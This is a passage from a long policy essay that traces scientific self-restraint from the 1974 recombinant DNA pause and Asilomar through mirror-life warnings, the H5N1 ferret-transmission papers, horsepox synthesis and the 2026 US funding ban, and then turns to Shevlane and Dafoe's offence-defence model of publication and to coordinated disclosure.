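In a one-page letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

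Both requests came from a worry about *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that biologists were using. It is easy to grow in a laboratory, but strains of it also live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene inserted into it might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, with unpredictable effects. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the signatories asked only that colleagues think carefully before starting.

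The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might be postponed or never done.

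The letter's signatories were giving up work of their own. At least one of them had worked on each recombinant experiment the letter cites, so they were also the people best placed to ignore the pause.

### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg organised it with Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin. About 150 scientists from various countries came, along with lawyers and journalists.

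The letter had divided experiments into those to defer and those to allow. The participants at Asilomar instead sorted them by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and asked for stronger containment as the risk rose. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from very dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits, but most of the work could go ahead.

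The scale was based on little data. Participants assumed, for example, that DNA from animals closely related to humans was riskier because it was more likely to carry viruses that infect people. That was a reasonable guess, and the scale at least made it easy to correct. A funder could later move an experiment down a level without reopening the whole debate.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel prizewinners argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants started on guidelines only when the lawyers brought up liability and laboratory leaks.

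In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that set the level of containment required for each class of experiment. It made compliance a condition of its grants, so a university scientist who ignored the rules risked losing the laboratory's funding. Companies that paid for their own research had no such reason to comply.

### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested against the letter, but the National Library of Medicine says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim can only mean that no violation became known. That is still a much better record than in 1939, when one refusal from Paris ended Szilard's scheme.

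Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and the leading ones had signed. Scientists also had little to gain by cheating, because biologists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed that they had broken the pause.

The NIH had no rules to enforce in 1974, but the letter asked its director to write some, and scientists who depended on its grants could see that defying the pause might hurt their funding later. This probably mattered most to American scientists, though the letter addressed scientists worldwide.

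Researchers also gave up relatively little by waiting. The letter set no end date, but the meeting it called for took place only seven months later. In the meantime, biologists could do other recombinant work, and their rivals were waiting too. Because all these conditions were present at once, it is hard to say which of them the pause needed. A ten-year pause would have been much harder to accept, especially for a young scientist who needed results to get a job.

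### Criticisms of Asilomar

Most of the people who judged the danger at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. Campos points out that technical questions dominated and that the participants did not discuss whom the technology would affect. Critics also complain that the organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

Berg defended the narrow agenda by saying that the meeting had only a few days and that the urgent problem was the safety of experiments people were about to start. Defenders add that hardly anyone outside the field could have estimated the risks in 1975, and that the scientists had publicly raised the alarm themselves, against their own short-term interest.

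An episode in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supports both sides to some extent. In July 1976, weeks after the NIH guidelines appeared, the city council voted for a moratorium on some recombinant work at Harvard and MIT. The city then asked a panel of residents to study the issue, and the panel let the research proceed under the NIH rules with some extra precautions. So outsiders who looked at the evidence came close to the experts' answer, but local people had wanted a say in the decision.

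The reply about weapons is weaker. Containment rules protect against accidents, but they don't stop a government that wants the organism to be dangerous. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them in secret.

Other critics thought Asilomar had been too cautious. Watson, who had signed the letter, later regarded the alarm as a mistake. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated, and the disasters the signatories had feared did not occur. They seem to have overestimated the danger, but they could not have known that in 1974, and they gave up little to find out.

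### A warning about something nobody can make

Nearly fifty years later, another group of biologists asked their field to stop, this time before anyone could do the experiment. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed building blocks for DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that the ability to do so is 10 to 30 years away.

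Some of the people who now oppose mirror bacteria once wanted to create them. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. They hoped to use such cells to make long-lasting drugs and learn how life began. That year the foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota shared in the funding. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there.

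Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, used funding from the charity Open Philanthropy to start reading about the risks. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman, hoping for the same, consulted immunologists and ecologists, but none could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, which Adamala had joined, invited experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed that she had not raised the danger herself.

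The result was *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in December alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter and the genome pioneers Craig Venter and George Church, and worked in countries including China, India, Japan, Brazil and Britain. Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments.

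They argue that immune systems might not recognise a mirror bacterium, because they identify invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. The bacterium could then multiply inside the body and kill its host, and the same could happen in animals and plants. It could also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

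They did not think containment would solve this. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium that depends on an artificial nutrient, but others could remove that safeguard fairly easily once the bacterium existed. They also saw little benefit to justify the risk, because chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror cells.

The authors asked for several things:

- Nobody should create mirror bacteria, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.
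- Governments should not permit research with that goal, and funders should say that they will not pay for it.
- Rules should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.
- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

They wanted no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, or on most work on synthetic cells.

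### Meetings and official responses

In February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar conference, scientists met there again and discussed mirror life. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the 38 authors described this in an essay for Think Global Health and wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

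A conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris followed in June 2025. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, announced that it would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, judged the risks of self-replicating mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. In September the National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting. Its organisers wrote in The Straits Times (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, 2026) that in July the United States had stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but that no binding global ban existed and funding rules did not cover much privately paid research.

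### The dissent

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, supports caution but thinks the alarm goes far beyond what the science supports. When the warning came out, he told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts*, 2024). Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of threats to the human race, though he also wants more study.

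Other sceptics question the biology. Some sugar chains on microbes' surfaces already come in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and immune systems recognise both. At a National Academies workshop, some speakers argued that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism, and that it was too early to choose measures against the risk. The National Academies held the workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity that several of the scientists behind the warning helped to found, so the campaigners have at least listened to their critics.

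These objections show that the danger is uncertain, which "Confronting risks of mirror life," the *Science* paper, also says. They are weaker as reasons to build a mirror bacterium. Doubts about feasibility are an especially weak argument against a ban, since nothing is lost by banning something impossible. The harm would come from banning intermediate steps that are useful in themselves.

The practical dispute is therefore about where to stop. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and tend not to provoke immune reactions, which makes them attractive as medicines. More than 20 approved drugs already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times. Zhu wants to build mirror ribosomes, the structures in which cells assemble proteins, because they might make such drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Adamala wants to stop short of mirror ribosomes because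 she thinks that once they exist, the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward.

The *Science* article did not list ribosomes among the things to prevent, so her position goes further than the 38 authors' joint proposal. Zhu's worry about lost research applies more strongly to a ban on mirror ribosomes than to that original proposal. The loss to medicine would depend on how far chemical methods improve, and they are improving. It seems reasonable to leave the chemistry unrestricted and ask for much more evidence before anyone builds a working mirror ribosome.

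### How the two cases compare

The Berg letter said the risk of recombinant DNA was undemonstrated. Ornes is therefore wrong to count that pause as a response to demonstrated risk when suggesting that earlier self-governance may hold few lessons for mirror life. The more important difference is that after 1975 scientists could run the milder recombinant DNA experiments under containment, watch what happened and relax the rules. Researchers can test how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but they cannot see how a mirror bacterium behaves in the wild without making one. The first pause also had a natural end at a meeting a few months away, and the 2024 request has no such endpoint.

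On the other hand, scientists give up very little by heeding an early warning. In 1974 several groups were about to do the recombinant DNA experiments, whereas no group can make a mirror bacterium today. The restraint of scientists who have renounced making one is encouraging, but nobody has yet had to keep that promise when close to succeeding.

By the time a mirror cell is within reach, many more groups may be involved. The warning was designed to leave most synthetic-cell research unrestricted, and that research could eventually show how to start up a mirror cell. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, built from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the organisers of the Singapore meeting do not regard it as alive, but they think there may be less time to make rules than people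 had believed.

Enforcement will be harder too. *The Economist* argued in October 2026 that voluntary rules like those of 1975 will not be enough, because biotechnology is now much larger, more profitable and more international, with China a major participant. The article, which Interia published in Polish as *Trwają prace nad "życiem lustrzanym"*, proposed that governments ban public and private work towards mirror life and require suppliers to report suspicious orders. Involving suppliers is sensible because even a laboratory that needs no grant has to obtain materials.

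Governments would also have to trust one another. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States work openly with China and promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, so a government that believes the warning gains nothing by building one first. Kalra and colleagues worry more about people who reject the warning, or who think they could control the organism or use it as a weapon.

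## The bird flu papers and the rules that followed

Biologists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. In the bird flu case, two laboratories had already finished a dangerous experiment and sent their papers to journals in 2011, so the US government could only try to limit what other people read. That attempt failed within months. Over the next fifteen years the government shifted from restricting publication to restricting funding, and by 2026 it was refusing to fund such experiments at all.

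### Seven kinds of experiment

The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), led to the creation of the board that reviewed the bird flu papers. Two earlier papers had alarmed security specialists. According to the National Academies, Australian researchers reported in 2001 that they had created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and another group then investigated why the smallpox virus is so much more harmful than the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Some readers thought this research was valuable for treating disease, while others thought it gave terrorists a "roadmap".

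Fink's committee listed seven kinds of experiment that someone should review before scientists ran them or published the results. They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful
- help a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
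- help someone turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon

The committee did not propose banning any of these, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also asked for a national advisory board, which became the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

The NSABB could only make recommendations. One of its first cases was a paper on reconstructing the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The board approved publication but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* printed the paper without them.

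### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate among people who catch it at about 60 per cent. Until 2011 nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, found that it could by each producing viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

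The official statements appear in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). On 20 December 2011 the NIH announced that the NSABB wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The US health department passed this on to the authors and editors as non-binding advice. It also promised to set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need, such as scientists who track flu outbreaks, to read the omitted details.

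The board's members explained their recommendation in *Science* in January. It was unanimous, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences. They admitted that the risk was hard to assess, because it depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people and on how well prepared health services were. But they thought the worst case was a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They also thought most of the benefit came from simply knowing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, because governments could start preparing without knowing how the laboratories had adapted the virus.

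People who wanted full publication answered that the details were useful too, because scientists who collect virus samples from birds could look for the same mutations and might recognise a dangerous strain earlier. Withholding the details also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply samples to foreign laboratories, and in May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed on terms for sharing the viruses and the benefits of studying them. Those countries could reasonably object if an American committee kept the results from them.

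On 20 January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments meant to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and on all work with the viruses that already did. The NIH and other US agencies promised to observe the pause. It lasted until January 2013, when the researchers ended it. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups already had their main results when the pause began, so it is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the moratorium of 1974, whose organisers gave up experiments they had not yet done.

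### The meeting in Geneva

In February, WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva, and they favored publishing both papers in full. Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, called the outcome unexpected because it went against the NSABB's advice. The experts preferred publishing everything after a delay to publishing part of it immediately. The delay was meant to let researchers explain the work to the public and let experts review the safety of the laboratories, where the altered viruses would stay.

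The group agreed on every major point except full publication, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The two dissenters were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute.

The choice of participants probably influenced the meeting's result. Infection Control Today lists the lead researchers of both studies, interested journals, the research's funders and the countries that had provided the viruses. Most of them had something to gain from publication. But the group also included directors of WHO's influenza laboratories, who were better able than most NSABB members to judge whether the details would help those laboratories.

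### Why selected readers never got the full text

The US government's plan to give flu specialists the mutations and the general public only the conclusions might have satisfied both sides. Nobody carried it out for these papers, for three main reasons.

No existing organisation could choose the readers. Someone would have had to decide what counted as a legitimate need, check each applicant, hold the full text, and deal with anyone who passed it on. The people who might need it worked in health ministries, universities and veterinary laboratories in dozens of countries. Foreign governments had little reason to trust an American list, and WHO would have needed its members to agree on the rules for an international one. Setting up such a system could easily have taken years, and the journals already had the papers.

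American export law also made it legally harder for Kawaoka to share his methods selectively, the more cautious option, than to publish them in full. The law exempts research that scientists openly publish, so he needed no licence to print the methods. Once he agreed to withhold them and send them only to selected foreigners, the exemption might no longer apply, and each transfer might need a licence.

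The information had also already left the two laboratories. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts. A government could still have reduced the number of new readers, but it could not have traced every copy or ruled out a leak.

The lack of a vetting body was probably the most serious of these obstacles. Governments can grant export licences, and a few leaked copies among flu specialists would have reached far fewer people than an article in *Science*. In March 2012 the NSABB still called a secure way to share sensitive findings essential, though it wrote that the design raised complex questions, many of them legal.

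### The board changes its mind

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. Members questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, provided he first clarified some scientific points.

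The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The 18 members had read the same manuscript and heard the same presentations, but they disagreed most sharply over what Fouchier's paper revealed. The majority thought that the mutations it described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so nobody could misuse the paper in the near term. The six dissenters thought that the altered viruses appeared just as harmful as the original strain, which is highly lethal in humans, and that the paper would help someone misuse the research directly.

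They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new evidence that knowing specific mutations could improve monitoring of flu in birds, pigs and people. They also worried that withholding the details would damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on. The dissenters replied that viruses in nature may evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so scientists who searched for these mutations might miss more important ones. They added that the existing monitoring network could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus fast enough to stop it spreading.

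Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that the authors had managed to explain how few changes viruses already in circulation would need. This is a good reason to watch those viruses, but it would also encourage anyone who wanted to make the changes deliberately. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to the NIH afterwards that officials had chosen the speakers and agenda in a way that favoured publication.

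The dissenters had a stronger case about the monitoring network, because a list of mutations does little for public health if laboratories take months to sequence a sample. An outsider can't easily say who was right about the danger of the paper itself. The majority did set a limit, though, writing that Fouchier should not add anything that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

The US health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, according to the NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

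### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European Union rules require a licence to export technology that could help make biological weapons, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States counted as an export. Fouchier called this censorship and said he would submit the paper without a licence. But he then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

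The legal dispute was over two exemptions, one for basic scientific research and one for information already in the public domain. Fouchier and his employer, Erasmus, said that the work was basic research and that most of its methods were already published. The government replied that the combination of methods and the results were new, and that officials could not enforce the rules if an author could escape them just by intending to publish.

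Erasmus went to court to establish that it had never needed the licence. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, partly because it thought the experiments had a practical aim and so went beyond basic research. An appeals court annulled that judgment in July 2015. It reasoned that Erasmus had received its licence and had nothing left to gain from the case, so it did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper.

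Dutch officials used an ordinary trade rule to review a scientific article before publication, a power that American courts rarely allow the US government. The officials approved the paper within days, but they could have refused the licence, and Fouchier would then have had to go to court before he could lawfully publish.

### Horsepox

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on making the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people and may be extinct in nature. But it is closely related to smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980 and which only two laboratories officially hold. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox.

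*Science* had turned the paper down. Its editor told Evans that it didn't add enough biological knowledge to justify the administrative burden of handling a dual-use paper. *Nature Communications* also declined. A dual-use research committee at *PLOS ONE* reviewed the manuscript and decided that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. The two refusals delayed publication but didn't prevent it, as often happens when any one of several journals can publish a paper on its own.

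Evans and Noyce worked at the University of Alberta, and Lederman ran Tonix, an American drug company that paid for the research and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans argued that the experiment settled a question governments had been avoiding. Other scientists had made the much smaller polio virus from scratch in 2002, and experts had warned for years that making smallpox would eventually be possible too. He thought people would take the warning seriously only after someone had made a virus from the same family as smallpox.

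His critics accepted that the danger already existed but thought the paper made it worse. They argued that it gave less experienced groups a tested method to start from, rather than just the knowledge that the work was possible in principle. They also saw little need for the vaccine, because safer smallpox vaccines were already available or far along in development.

The critics had the stronger argument. Evans had told a WHO committee about the experiment in November 2016, and the press reported it in July 2017. Governments therefore had their warning at least six months before the methods appeared in print. Publishing the methods helped other researchers check the work and build on it, but it added very little to the warning.

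American rules on dangerous research could not have stopped the horsepox experiment. It took place in Canada with a company's money, and horsepox was not on the list of pathogens the rules covered.

### From reviewing papers to reviewing grants

The United States had issued that list on 29 March 2012, the day before the NSABB announced its change of mind. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the new policy required federal agencies to review the risks of the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. They looked for seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. If an agency found a risk it could not otherwise reduce, it could classify the work, withdraw the funding or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily.

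The NSABB strongly supported this earlier review. Its members had just spent months on two papers whose results could not be undone. Like Fink's committee, they wanted problems caught early in a project.

A second policy, in September 2014, moved part of the oversight to universities and other institutions. Researchers had to tell their institution if they worked with any of the 15 agents, and a local committee then assessed the risks. Institutions that took federal money for life science had to follow these rules even for projects with other funding.

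Accidents in government laboratories changed the debate in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. The argument in 2012 had mostly been about how a malicious reader might use a paper, but critics now asked whether a virus might escape during the research itself. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. People called this "gain-of-function" research because the experiments give a virus new abilities. The pause covered a narrow group of experiments and lasted more than three years.

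The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new framework. A panel of officials would now weigh the benefits and risks of a research proposal before the NIH funded it, if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in humans. The panel reviewed very few proposals, and its early approvals included flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The department did not publish the panel's reasoning, and several scientists objected that the public could not judge the quality of the review.

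In May 2024 the government combined these rules into one policy with a longer list of pathogens, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. In June an NIH notice (2025) ended support for such work by foreign groups in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended support everywhere else. The replacement policy took more than 14 months to appear, and the suspension stayed in place throughout.

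### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and came out on 28 July. It forbids federal funding for any research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society.

The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the policy, points out that most of the outcomes come from Fink's list. The policy leaves out turning a pathogen into a weapon, and adds making a population more susceptible and re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent. The important change is that an experiment Fink's committee wanted someone to discuss can now lose all its federal funding.

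The policy also drops the list of pathogens. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026), the rules may now apply to work on any biological agent. This closes the gap created by leaving horsepox off the list, at least for federally funded work, but many more scientists now have to assess their own projects. Each applicant must state in writing whether the proposed work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

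A new federal review body examines the "potential" cases and recommends funding only if it finds that the project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. Research is dangerous if it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and potentially dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Neither threshold is defined by a number, so the two categories are hard to distinguish. A scientist who guesses wrong can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

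The policy places no new obligations on journals, but it advises them to consider special procedures for manuscripts on potentially dangerous research, such as a stricter review than usual. If a journal asks authors to flag such research in a cover letter, the authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information that came with their grant.

Those limits could matter more than the advice to editors. A project's risk plan can include notifying publishers before submission and other controls on sharing information, and the researcher must accept the plan to get the money. Institutions must also avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security. These terms are hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive, under which the government was to use classification to restrict the results of federally funded basic research. Their effect will depend largely on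 how often agencies include them in grants.

Scientists may still use federal money to develop biological software, and even to design new forms of biological agents on a computer, unless the project involves a country, institution or person of concern. The prohibition applies once someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory and the agent meets the definition. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration had warned a year earlier that AI could help malicious people make pathogens. The policy still does not specify who may obtain the software or its training data, which proposals for graded access try to address.

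The H5N1 dispute was about information that a stranger might use, and a published design is also such information. This weakens the case for treating design and construction differently, which is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone.

An institution that receives any federal funding for life science must check all of its life science research, including projects that companies or charities pay for. Every year it must report dangerous and potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages these institutions to make plans for stopping dangerous work, but the funding ban covers only federal money. Institutions that receive no federal money don't have to report, though the government encourages them to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for funding.

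### The argument over the ban

In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Supporters think the experiments were never worth the danger. Wain-Hobson argues that twenty years of them have not reduced the risk of pandemics, and he expects the policy to rule out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy's wording seems to cover that work, since both groups set out to make a dangerous virus spread in a new kind of host.

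The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objects that the categories are so broad that the ban will interfere with ordinary infectious disease work. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* she thought the policy was intended to chill infectious disease research in general.

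The policy does allow for the development of vaccines and treatments, and reviewers are told in a footnote to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. But a scientist who faces a vague definition and a five-year exclusion may avoid even permitted work. Pathogens change when researchers grow them or test drugs against them, so harmless projects can come close to several of the seven outcomes. The ASM's worry about breadth is therefore more convincing than a general defence of gain-of-function research. Clear worked examples from the agencies would partly address that worry.

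Those examples had not appeared by the autumn. One part of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. The NIH's notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. A summary published that day by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentioned no agency guidance. Federally funded projects that the NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

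In August the NIH (2026) also proposed a biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The new policy would cover all biohazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research. It would govern how laboratories handle dangerous material, while the July policy governs which experiments the government pays for.

Neither would apply to a company that does research with its own money. According to a footnote on the first page of the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. Officials have so far promised only to explore such legislation.

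## When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

The American biosecurity board split over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper because its members disagreed about how much publishing it would help attackers and defenders. The offence–defence balance of publication describes whether publishing a result helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks disagreements about this balance into separate questions. The paper was written for AI researchers but uses examples from several fields.

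They consider only security. They accept that a paper's other possible benefits, such as new medicines or better science, can justify publishing it even if it makes misuse more likely.

### What attackers gain

Publication adds less harm the more likely attackers are to get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers.

Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument, and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The Corson panel took nearly the opposite view when it asked whether anyone else could release the same technology. The panel's view is right when the others will publish anyway, since withholding then gives up the benefits of publication and prevents nothing. But if the others are still deciding, and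 each publishes because it expects the rest to, then the work is released because they all accepted the argument.

To use a paper, attackers also have to notice it, understand it and have any skills and equipment it doesn't provide. Some publications, such as a program that breaks into a particular system, are almost sufficient on their own, while others are useless without a large investment. Defensive research can help attackers too, because the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

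The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on which part of a project is published. An original idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and a trained model's weights help those who cannot afford to train one. A researcher can therefore change who benefits by choosing which parts to release.

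### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know about the danger. A warning is valuable when many attacks are possible and nobody had noticed this one, but it adds little when the danger is obvious. The benefit of publishing then depends on how many more people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how quickly and cheaply it can be distributed.

In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with the key to one door could work out the master key for a whole building. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people routinely publish flaws. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

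### Putting the two sides together

Shevlane and Dafoe do the weighing in words, but it amounts to a subtraction:

change in expected harm = expected harm if published − expected harm if withheld

In a simple model, the expected harm from misuse is N × p × L, where N is the number of attempted attacks, p is the chance that each succeeds, and L is the average damage from a successful attack. Publishing makes misuse worse if it increases this product. It tends to raise N, and it lowers p if defenders can use the published work.

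Suppose, with invented numbers, that without publication attackers would make ten attempts and succeed in five. Publication triples the attempts to 30 but also leads to a fix that cuts the success rate to one in ten, so only three succeed and publishing has helped. Without the fix, half of the 30 attempts would have succeeded, making 15. If L stays the same, publishing reduces harm only when the success rate falls by a larger factor than the number of attempts rises.

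The size of L doesn't change which option is better, but the harm from choosing wrongly grows in proportion to L. Timing also matters, because attackers can start on the day of publication, while p stays high until people have installed the fix.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner never intended, such as reading private files. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing such flaws often favours defenders. A programmer can usually write a correction, called a patch, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically over the internet. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

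In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw in a program to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain it, and publishes the details after a set delay. During the delay, the vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and releases a patch.

People mainly disagree about what to do when the vendor is slow. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers let vendors set the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish even without a patch. In 2021 it added an incentive, described in its *90+30 policy*. If a vendor released a patch within the 90 days, the team waited until 30 days after the patch to publish, so that users had time to install it.

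### Whether deadlines speed up patches

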